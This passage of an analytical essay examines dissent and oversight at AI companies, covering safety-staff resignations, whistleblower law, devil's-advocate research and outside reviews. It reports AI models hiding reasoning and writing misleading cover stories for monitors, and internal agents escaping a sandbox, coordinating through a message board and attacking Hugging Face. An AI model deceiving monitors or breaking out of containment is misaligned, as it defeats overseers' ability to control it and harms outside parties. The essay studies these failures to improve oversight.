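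The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning AI much more capable than people.

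David Robinson left OpenAI less than a month later and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson described his colleagues as smart and hard-working, but wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports his view that the inevitable failures become more serious as models become more capable.

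Robinson was disputing part of an official future. Trial and error is a sensible way to improve a product if every failure is small enough for the company to learn from and repair. Operators of nuclear power stations cannot work that way, so they plan slowly and install several layers of backup. Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from these operators.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, also reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model that same week, after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

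The broadest account, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), appeared on 24 November. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. The newest models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

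OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and pointed to delays it had accepted in training a recent model. Anthropic's reply is a fair answer to anyone who thinks cancelling a release removes the danger, since the Hugging Face agents ran mostly on an unreleased model, but it does not address the employees who wanted training itself to stop.

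Two dozen sources cannot show how common these fears are in companies with thousands of staff, and worried people are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. But the article is good evidence that people inside the companies are having this argument. The sources' anonymity suggests that many of them still consider it risky to join in under their own names.

### What the law protects

Coxon and Robinson went public as they left. An employee who wants to report a danger and keep their job needs legal protection, which depends on what they report and to whom.

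| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate |
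| The EU's AI Act and Whistleblower Directive, together since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |
| US federal securities laws | Mainly employees of listed companies, and people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission | Securities violations, such as misleading investors | The Commission, and in some cases managers or Congress |

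California's special protection is narrow. A researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, might not count as someone who manages safety risks, and the protection does not cover warnings posted on social media. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, so a covered employee can report a violation of the framework without proving that a catastrophe is likely. An older California law protects employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or their managers.

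SB 53 also addresses structural secrecy. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A warning can therefore reach them even if a manager does not pass it on. But this process is far too slow for an emergency. Only two weeks passed between OpenAI's alert of 27 June and the start of the attack on Hugging Face.

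The EU protects more kinds of people, but only when they report a breach of its rules. The AI Act exempts some research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so an employee worried about an unreleased model may not know whether the protection applies.

Federal whistleblower protection depends mostly on laws written for investors. An engineer who says that a listed company misled shareholders about safety has stronger legal protection than one who says only that a model is dangerous. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that senators introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of AI security vulnerabilities and dangers to public safety.

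### What departures do to the people who stay

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that is getting worse by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. Those who care most about quality often leave first, so the organisation loses the people who would have complained most effectively. Nigeria's state railway, for example, stayed bad partly because its most demanding customers had switched to lorries.

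The same process could make an AI company's staff more alike. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees are deeply worried about its work, and 30% of the worried employees and 5% of the others leave each year. After three years without new hires, about 69 of the remaining 755 employees would be worried, a drop from 20% to 9%. Hiring would probably not restore their share, because many worried people reportedly refuse to join.

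The effect on discussion could be larger than you would expect from these numbers. If the people who leave would have spoken first in a meeting, quieter doubters may stop speaking too, as in the example of the six engineers. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who left after Brundage did, said that the departures of important colleagues had changed the culture, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*.

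*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) is an open letter of 8 October from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. In it, he admitted that he had for years played down his colleagues' warnings and believed "what I needed to believe" so that he could continue his own research. Someone who stays at one of these companies to be a voice for caution may be reasoning in the same way.

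Whether leaving helps depends partly on how much influence the person has. A researcher who can stop a training run gives up a lot of influence by leaving, while one whose objections have had no effect for two years gives up little. Hirschman also argued that the possibility of leaving gives objections some of their force, because managers have more reason to listen to people they might lose. This works only if managers want to keep those people, and a company that finds its safety researchers a nuisance might be relieved to see them go.

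A public resignation combines exit with voice. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two serving Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. There is no evidence yet that his departure changed a decision at either company.

### Do the companies fail to see the danger?

The main alternative to the idea that an official future blinds the companies is that they see the danger and proceed because they have reasons to. Bengio told the UN Security Council on 23 September that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Hubinger's estimate and the warnings in "An Alien Mind" and "Pacing the Frontier" support this. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon's resignation differed from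 earlier ones because important staff still at the company endorsed his view. People who were blind to the danger, or afraid to mention it, would not have done so.

Insiders say both that people in the industry recognise the risks but continue anyway and that they fail to grasp them. According to Stanciuc, Coxon says researchers see the hazards clearly but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. But *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports Coxon's warning that the industry has not internalised the "civilizational stakes". Some employees in Mills's November article said executives were out of touch with the risks, and others feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

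The explanations are compatible if they concern different dangers. An executive can believe that AI might kill everyone without knowing that agents are leaving each other notes in a software store, and that belief would not help an on-call engineer decide which test to stop. On the public evidence, leaders recognise the general danger but have acted on it only in part. They have also missed particular dangers, including the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

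A company may be unwilling to slow down only because its competitors wouldn't have to, or it may simply prefer the money. Lobbying offers a partial test, since a company worried only about competitors should welcome rules that bind everyone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who says that OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. That counts against the idea that OpenAI is worried only about competitors, though a company could support regulation and still think a particular state bill was badly written.

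OpenAI shelved a launch and Anthropic postponed a training run, which a company that cared only about speed would not have done. These delays count against the bleakest version of the incentive thesis, but they were fairly short and addressed known problems, so they do not show what either company would do if safety required it to stop for a year.

Better evidence would come from what leaders wrote before an incident and what they do when circumstances change.

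| Observation | If leaders do not see the danger | If they see it and proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Private forecasts from before an incident | They gave it a low probability or never mentioned it | They gave it a substantial probability |
| A convincing demonstration of the danger | They change the schedule | They accept the result and keep the schedule |
| Competitors agree to a delay that outsiders can verify | They see no reason to join | They join if competition was the reason, but not if profit was |
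| Precautions that cost little and delay nothing | They do not take them | They take them readily |

These observations are hardest to interpret when incentives have changed what people believe. Bengio says his love of his work once did this to him. Such a person sincerely does not see the danger, but only because they would lose something by seeing it. An anonymous survey could ask the same employees to estimate the risk before they join, after their shares vest and a year after they leave. If their estimates rose once they had nothing left to lose, incentives had probably influenced their beliefs as well as their actions. However, people who leave may also become more pessimistic to justify having left.

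Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies log every safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it up by a route that avoids managers under pressure to launch. Combined with a survey, the log could show where disagreement was failing. If the survey found that forty engineers had serious doubts about a launch but the log contained only two objections, most of them had kept quiet. If the log contained thirty objections but executives had seen only three, the reporting lines were at fault. If executives had answered all thirty and still launched on the original date, their answers would show whether they thought the engineers were wrong or thought the risk was worth taking.

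## What devil's advocates can and cannot do

When employees keep their doubts to themselves, a company can appoint a devil's advocate, a person or unit whose job is to argue against the prevailing view, whatever they believe. According to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the Catholic Church introduced the role in 1587 so that somebody would look for everything bad about a candidate for sainthood. It abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it asked one of her fiercest critics, the writer Christopher Hitchens, to argue against her. Unlike an official assigned to object, Hitchens believed his own argument, but the Church decided that it was irrelevant.

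Before a company decides on a plan, managers would choose a devil's advocate and give them the evidence behind it, not just the planners' summary. The advocate would identify the plan's assumptions and argue to the decision-makers that they are wrong. The decision-makers would then have to change the plan or explain why they won't. A related method, dialectical inquiry, also requires the challenger to propose a different plan based on opposite assumptions. If a plan for testing an AI agent assumes that a sandbox will contain it, a devil's advocate would argue that the agent could escape. Someone using dialectical inquiry might also propose running the test on computers with no network connection.

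A devil's advocate mainly helps when people have evidence of a danger but do not recognise it. It helps much less when nobody has gathered the evidence, or when executives understand the danger and have decided to launch anyway.

### Experiments with assigned critics

In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan published a laboratory study in which groups of MBA students worked on a business problem. Some groups used devil's advocacy, some used dialectical inquiry, and others talked until they reached a consensus. The first two methods led to better recommendations than consensus did, but members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions.

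*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared the same three methods among fast-advancing middle managers. Again, both kinds of structured disagreement produced better decisions than consensus and did not differ from each other. Managers in those groups reconsidered their own assumptions more, but they accepted the group's decision less. That could be a problem for a company, because the people who lose the argument may have to carry out the plan. With practice, however, groups made better decisions and made them faster, and their members reacted more favourably.

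Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled earlier experiments, mainly to compare devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with an "expert" approach, in which planners give decision-makers a single recommendation that nobody challenges. Devil's advocacy did better than the expert approach, while the results for dialectical inquiry were less clear. This matters for official futures because an unchallenged plan usually reaches leaders with only one set of assumptions.

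Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies spanning fifty years. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in real organisations supported dialectical inquiry. Most participants in the experiments were students, and Fjermestad notes that the experiments left out leadership.

Students have little to lose by criticising a classmate's plan, but an engineer who criticises a chief executive's plan may be risking a promotion. An assigned role could be more useful in a company because it gives the engineer an excuse to speak, or less useful if the engineer chooses only safe objections. The study of middle managers partly answers the complaint about students, but those managers were still in a laboratory, where nobody could overrule an advocate to meet a launch date.

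### Does the advocate have to mean it?

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth suspected that pretending to disagree would work less well than actually disagreeing. In her first experiment, which Spirituality & Health describes, four people separated by partitions discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, choosing from eight bands ranging from under $75,000 to more than $525,000. Every participant favoured less than $150,000.

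The computer actually supplied all the other people's messages. In some groups everyone seemed to agree, while in others one person argued for a much larger award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides fairly evenly, but those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for their original position.

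Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether it would help if people knew what a devil's advocate believed. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and each participant then suggested as many solutions as possible. The advocate's own opinion was either unknown to the group, known to conflict with the assigned argument, or known to match it. Only a sincere dissenter improved the number or quality of solutions, even though the advocate who was known to agree with the argument held the same opinion as the dissenter and used the same words.

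But the "sincere" dissenter was also an accomplice typing from a script, so the benefit came from the participants' belief that she had chosen to object. This is awkward for companies, because an employee who truly disagrees may become less persuasive once a manager names them devil's advocate.

Managers have good reason to pay less attention to an assigned objection than to a voluntary one. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 5% chance that a sandbox is unsafe. One colleague would object 40% of the time if it were unsafe and 5% of the time if it were safe. An objection from that colleague should raise the manager's estimate to about 30%. An advocate who has to object to every plan would object in either case, so the objection alone should leave the estimate at 5%, and the manager can learn only from the advocate's arguments.

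This does not explain the whole result, since participants knew that the third advocate believed what she was arguing. Nemeth suggests that people interact differently with someone who is playing a part because they cannot hope to change that person's mind. Her experiments also measured thoughts and ideas, not whether decisions were correct. An injury case has no correct award, and a group that comes up with more solutions could still choose a bad one.

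Other experiments came closer to a workplace. *Productive conflict in group decision making* describes a 2002 experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) describes groups allocating money over several decisions. Groups were less likely to keep backing a losing option when they had both people who really disagreed and a member assigned to play devil's advocate.

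Some researchers have tried using an AI model as the devil's advocate. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites evidence that people often argue weakly for things they don't believe. It also cites an earlier test in which an AI advocate could improve groups' predictions of risk under the right conditions. An AI model can't lose a promotion by objecting, but everyone knows that somebody told it to object, which is a reason to doubt its objections. A company that asked its own model to criticise a plan for containing that model would have a further reason to doubt the answer.

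### Israel's review unit and the Hamas attack

Israeli military intelligence has had a permanent devil's advocate since 1974. According to Al Majalla, it set up the Department of Control on the recommendation of the committee that investigated the surprise attack of 1973. The job of the unit, nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra (roughly "the opposite turned out to be true" in Aramaic), is to check and contradict other branches' assessments.

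The unit's head did object before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report on a letter he wrote that December. In it, he said that four times between 21 and 27 September he had challenged the belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. He sent two notes to decision-makers across the army and the government, spoke at an annual strategic assessment session, and repeated the argument at a weekly debate in front of the head of military intelligence.

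The officer argued in his notes that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were normalizing relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. This account comes from the officer himself, two months after the attack, when he had good reason to want credit for the warning. But he said the notes had gone to many people, who could have contradicted him if he had invented the notes.

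If his account is accurate, the unit did its basic job and leaders did not act on its warnings. Acting on them might not have been enough, though. He warned at a strategic level of a confrontation, which could have meant rocket fire, and did not describe thousands of fighters crossing the border. The American defence think tank NIPP (2024) writes that on the morning of 7 October neither Israeli intelligence nor the leadership remotely expected what happened.

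Other people had more specific evidence. Lawfare reports that a junior officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, wrote three warnings over six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on civilians and military targets. Women who watched the border reported suspicious activity near the fence. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes a sergeant's email warning that "the sword is coming". It also quotes a lieutenant colonel who responded to such warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me."

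These people believed what they were saying, so sincerity was not enough either. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* blames a hierarchy that gave too little respect to women and junior staff. It also says staff passed on single-source reports without context. A former head of the review unit argues that strategic warning must combine all sources, because one raw report rarely persuades anyone.

It isn't clear how much of this evidence the review unit saw. Unit 8200 says it sent everything to the analysts in the research division, but *Unit 8200 could have save Israel from Oct. 7* (Limor, 2023) reports that the unit appears not to have shared the relevant intelligence. According to headlines in Ynet's *IDF Military Intelligence*, the army's investigation found missed warnings and a false sense of security, and the chief of staff did not know about "Jericho Wall", Israel's name for a Hamas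 invasion plan it had obtained. Some evidence was never collected. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that Unit 8200 had chosen not to track Hamas's lower-ranking commanders.

The review unit apparently had good access to leaders and an argument about why Hamas might attack. The sergeant had evidence of how Hamas was preparing to attack, but much less access to leaders. Levite objected that the warnings about rehearsals did not show an intention to attack. The unit's argument could have helped to show that intention, so a paper combining it with the sergeant's evidence would have been much harder to dismiss.

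Leaders might still have dismissed the warning. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that political leaders' worldviews and priorities explain whether they challenge, discount or ignore warnings. Leaders' failure to respond is the best-supported explanation, and a lack of specific information probably made it easier for them not to respond. A devil's advocate can correctly challenge the prevailing assumption without knowing what is about to happen.

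### Team B and the biased challenger

A challenger can also be wrong. In the mid-1970s the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought American intelligence was underestimating Soviet strategic weapons. It proposed giving outside experts the same secret data to see whether they would reach different conclusions. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. The government's analysts became known as Team A and the outside experts as Team B.

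There were three B Teams. *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1978) found that the two on technical questions had a useful exchange with the government's analysts and clearly improved the work. The third, on Soviet objectives, went much less well. Its members represented only one part of the range of opinion, which "predetermined" the outcome, and they spent much of their time criticising old estimates instead of producing new ones. Paul Warnke, an arms control official, wrote that all of them had "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm" (quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*).

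The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. Someone then leaked a one-sided account of the exercise to the press. Senator Gary Hart, in a separate statement, argued that the exercise had intimidated analysts with more balanced views, who already had the right to record their dissent in an official estimate.

The committee did not judge which side was right about the Soviet Union, but the historian Anne Cahn did. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* quotes her view that Team B had enough information to know the country was in severe decline. Team B counted missiles, tanks and soldiers but paid little attention to the quality of the weapons or the soldiers' morale, training and alcoholism. In its report, it even treated the lack of evidence for a new Soviet submarine-detection system as a possible sign that the Soviets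 had already deployed one. CIA analysts later made the same kind of mistake about Iraq.

Team B still has defenders. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that American analysts had bad habits, such as considering each Soviet weapons programme in isolation, and that some of these persist. The Senate committee also accepted some of Team B's criticisms. But a valid criticism of a method does not make the critic's own estimate accurate, and Team B probably judged the Soviet Union's underlying strength less accurately than the analysts it challenged.

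An AI company could repeat this mistake by choosing outside critics who all expect a catastrophe, or who all think the danger is exaggerated. The technical panels suggest that challengers do better with narrow questions that evidence can settle. Such a panel could determine whether an agent can reach the internet from a sandbox much more easily than whether the company's whole strategy is reckless.

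### Techniques for arguing with oneself

Intelligence agencies also teach analysts to challenge their own conclusions with set procedures called structured analytic techniques. One of the best known is Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst should choose the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

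*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half, chosen at random, received half a day of training. All 50 had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him, how common each fact was in each tribe, and each tribe's share of the population. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, the most likely at 46%.

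| What analysts did | Trained in the technique | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 relevant facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which facts best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how much the answer depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Gave a final answer that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
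| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The training made analysts more thorough in some ways, but no more likely to be right. Only five of the 25 followed the central rule of relying solely on evidence against each explanation. Most also ignored the base rates, which the technique does not tell analysts how to use. The Acanda tribe was about as likely as the Conda on the 12 facts alone, but it made up only 5% of the population, so its true chance was 8%. An engineer who ignores base rates when comparing a rare danger with a common bug will raise too many false alarms.

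The experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable benefit or harm to accuracy. The analysts had only about 14 months' experience on average, and real problems rarely come with exact probabilities. Dhami and colleagues reply that a technique that doesn't help with a neat problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That is plausible, but a table may be more useful when there is too much evidence to remember.

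A 2018 paper by Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock criticises structured techniques more generally. According to a summary by the Intelligence Studies Project (2017) at the University of Texas, one of the paper's main questions is whether such techniques improve analysis when nobody can reliably measure overcorrection. An analyst who is already too cautious will get worse after another warning about overconfidence. The techniques may also add random error, because they have many steps that analysts interpret differently.

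Devil's advocates can also cause overcorrection, because they always push people away from the prevailing view. This helps when people are too sure of that view, but does harm when that view is right. For example, an advocate who persuaded an AI company to give up on scaling in 2020 would have harmed the company.

*Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* reviewed 12 techniques and found moderate to strong evidence for three of them. American law has required analysts to use structured techniques since 2004, but Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that hardly anyone had systematically evaluated them. A simpler method may work better. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, improved accuracy substantially by correcting analysts' probabilities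 so that they added up properly and then combining several people's estimates.

### When the remedy is worth using

Dissent from people who believe what they are arguing has the best experimental support. A company should first look for someone who already disagrees with the plan and ask that person to present their own view, without calling it devil's advocacy. Greitemeyer and colleagues' result suggests that a formal challenge can still help when there is already real disagreement. If nobody disagrees, assigning an advocate is probably better than leaving the plan unchallenged, but managers should not treat the plan's survival as strong evidence that it is sound.

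Advocates also need the raw evidence. Suppose OpenAI had appointed one before it restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July 2026. The advocate would have found little to question in a summary saying that engineers had repaired the package store, but would have seen an obvious objection in the on-call notes from 27 June, which identified the agents' message board.

The case for rotating devil's advocates rests mainly on experience. Chief Learning Officer's *Cultivating Constructive Devil's Advocates* warns that colleagues stop listening to someone who always objects. In the 1970s Henry Wallich, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, complained that his repeated dissents had lost their effect. But an advocate replaced after a month would never learn enough to find a subtle fault. A company could instead change advocates once a year and appoint two at a time with different views. For example,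 one advocate might expect AI to progress faster than the plan assumes, and the other might expect it to progress more slowly. Choosing advocates with opposing views would also guard against repeating the one-sidedness of Team B.

Finally, leaders should have to answer the devil's advocate. The Israeli officer reached nearly everyone who mattered, yet the reports of his warnings do not mention a reply. Before a launch, an AI company could require executives to state in writing which part of the objection they reject and what evidence would change their minds. They could still write a polite answer and go ahead, but they would find it harder to claim later that they had not understood the warning.

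None of the experiments described here tested a duty to answer the advocate, and few tested advocates inside a working company. An AI company makes enough routine decisions to test both. For a year, it could randomly assign advocates to half of its sandbox reviews and require written answers to the advocate in half of those. Testers who did not know which reviews had included an advocate could then attack all the sandboxes and count the faults the reviewers had missed.

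## Red teams, outside reviewers and scenario exercises at AI companies

A red team attacks something to find its weaknesses, whereas a devil's advocate argues against a plan. At AI companies, the red team's target is usually a model or the computer systems around it. A technical red team might try to make a chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent, or try to break out of a sandbox. A strategic red team would instead attack the company's plan, perhaps by asking what happens to the safety schedule if the next model arrives a year early, or whether competitors are racing at all.

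A technical red team usually works within someone else's threat model. People who test a sandbox against one agent at a time can do that job very well and never learn what a thousand cooperating agents would do. OpenAI's network controls did not account for that danger in 2026.

### Who may attack the plan

The red teaming that OpenAI describes in public is mostly technical. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside red-teamers tested GPT-4o before its launch. They spoke 45 languages between them and had access to versions of the model from different stages of training. Their range of languages helps catch harmful answers in languages the developers don't speak, but it doesn't test the assumption that the danger begins at launch.

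Someone else would have to challenge the plan itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The group's members could presumably say that a timeline looks wrong, but their stated task is to advise on the level and type of safeguards.

Other companies' policies seem similar. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine features that such policies tend to share, including periodic revision and accountability, meaning oversight that encourages a company to carry out its policy properly. Neither of these requires anyone to argue that the company's forecasts, threat models or beliefs about competitors are mistaken. The public documents give no sign of a strategic red team, though a company might have one and keep it private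 because its work would reveal a good deal about the company's intentions.

Choosing the members of such a team would be difficult, as Team B showed, but the rest of the setup would not be hard. The team would need the company's internal forecasts, the deadlines for its safeguards and its leaders' beliefs about competitors, and the leaders would have to answer the team's report in writing.

### What outside reviewers may see and publish

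Outsiders are less likely than employees to share a company's official future. Their usefulness depends on what they can see, how much they rely on the company, and whether they can publish their findings without its permission.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the broadest review so far, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested the most capable internal models at all four and received non-public information about how staff used them. One red-teamer spent three weeks inside Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concludes that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

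backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary, explains the terms. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it used. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no company removed anything important to its conclusions.

For the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they had 1,196, from a much simpler search for agents that had used the message board. METR says it substantially expanded and revised its report after each return visit.

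To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators also took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. The result suggested that the agents in their sample accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This is a good way to test a company's selection of evidence without trusting the company.

| | Frontier Risk Report | Inquiry at OpenAI | What METR wants after serious incidents |
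|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Leading internal models at four companies, and some non-public information | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries and talks with nine researchers, but not the main model | Every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data |
| Independence | Companies chose whether to take part | OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models | Independent researchers lead the investigation or review it in depth |
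| Publication | Companies approved the use of non-public evidence | OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR said whether this affected its conclusions | Quick publication of basic facts, while a full investigation takes weeks or months |

The last column draws on The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR made that proposal before it began work at OpenAI, and it got considerably less than it asked for. The agreed questions did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

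Critics objected that this would not count as independent in any other industry, since OpenAI could redact the report and decline to invite the same people next time. Some wanted a public agency to investigate and decide what to publish, as happens with American plane crashes. The critics are right about the scope. Their objection to OpenAI's power over publication is weaker, because METR told readers that the redactions hid nothing important.

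A calculation shows why that statement is valuable. Suppose half of all companies have a serious fault, and reviewers report one at 80% of those companies and, by mistake, at 10% of the others. After a clean report, the chance of a fault is about 18%. If companies can quietly remove half of the bad findings, that chance rises to 39%. A reviewer who promises to disclose important redactions prevents most of this increase. But reviewers can't make a similar promise about questions the company never agreed to, because nobody knows what the answers would have been.

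Publication may not be enough either. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that other independent researchers found several security flaws at OpenAI and that the company at first dismissed them. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

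According to the same article, two employees warned top executives about security months before the agents escaped. Executives told them that tests had to move as quickly as possible so that models could launch on time. This makes it more likely that schedule pressure contributed to the Hugging Face attack than OpenAI's own accounts suggest, though it does not explain why staff let the tests continue on 27 June.

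Outside reviewers also depend on company employees who will answer their questions. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the inquiry, and Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside organisations. They acknowledge that several versions of events are circulating. Even if OpenAI had a good reason for the dismissals, staff who don't know it may tell the next reviewer less.

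### Testing a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, whereas the engineers who objected to the *Challenger* launch were expected to show that it was unsafe.

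OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. It says the company should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge as models improve, which makes safety harder to argue for than it is with aircraft or nuclear power.

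A Chinese news report by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

- The training team argues that its alignment training, its sandbox and its monitoring will keep the run safe.
- Another team member writes a "dissent report", which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
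- Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
- If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company activates a plan to pause every affected run.

The dissent report is a form of devil's advocacy that the training team has to answer. It could certainly include a challenge to the threat model behind a training run. It is a much less natural place to argue that the company has misjudged its competitors, since the safety case concerns one run.

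A good dissenter would examine whether the safeguards can fail together. Suppose the alignment training, the sandbox and the monitoring each fail in 10% of runs. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.1% of runs. But if a shared flaw also defeats all three in 2% of runs, the total is about 2.1%, or 21 times as high. The shared flaw could be as ordinary as a login that opens both the sandbox and the monitoring logs.

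If three executives hold vetoes and each independently catches half of the bad cases, together they will catch about 88% of them. If they all share the same assumptions about the future, they will tend to miss the same cases, and the second and third vetoes will add little. Giving a veto to someone outside the company would probably help more than giving one to a fourth executive.

### Auditors

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues proposed a more regular system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would use deep access to non-public information to check companies' safety and security claims. The four proposed levels of assurance range from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's six days at OpenAI were much closer to the lowest level.

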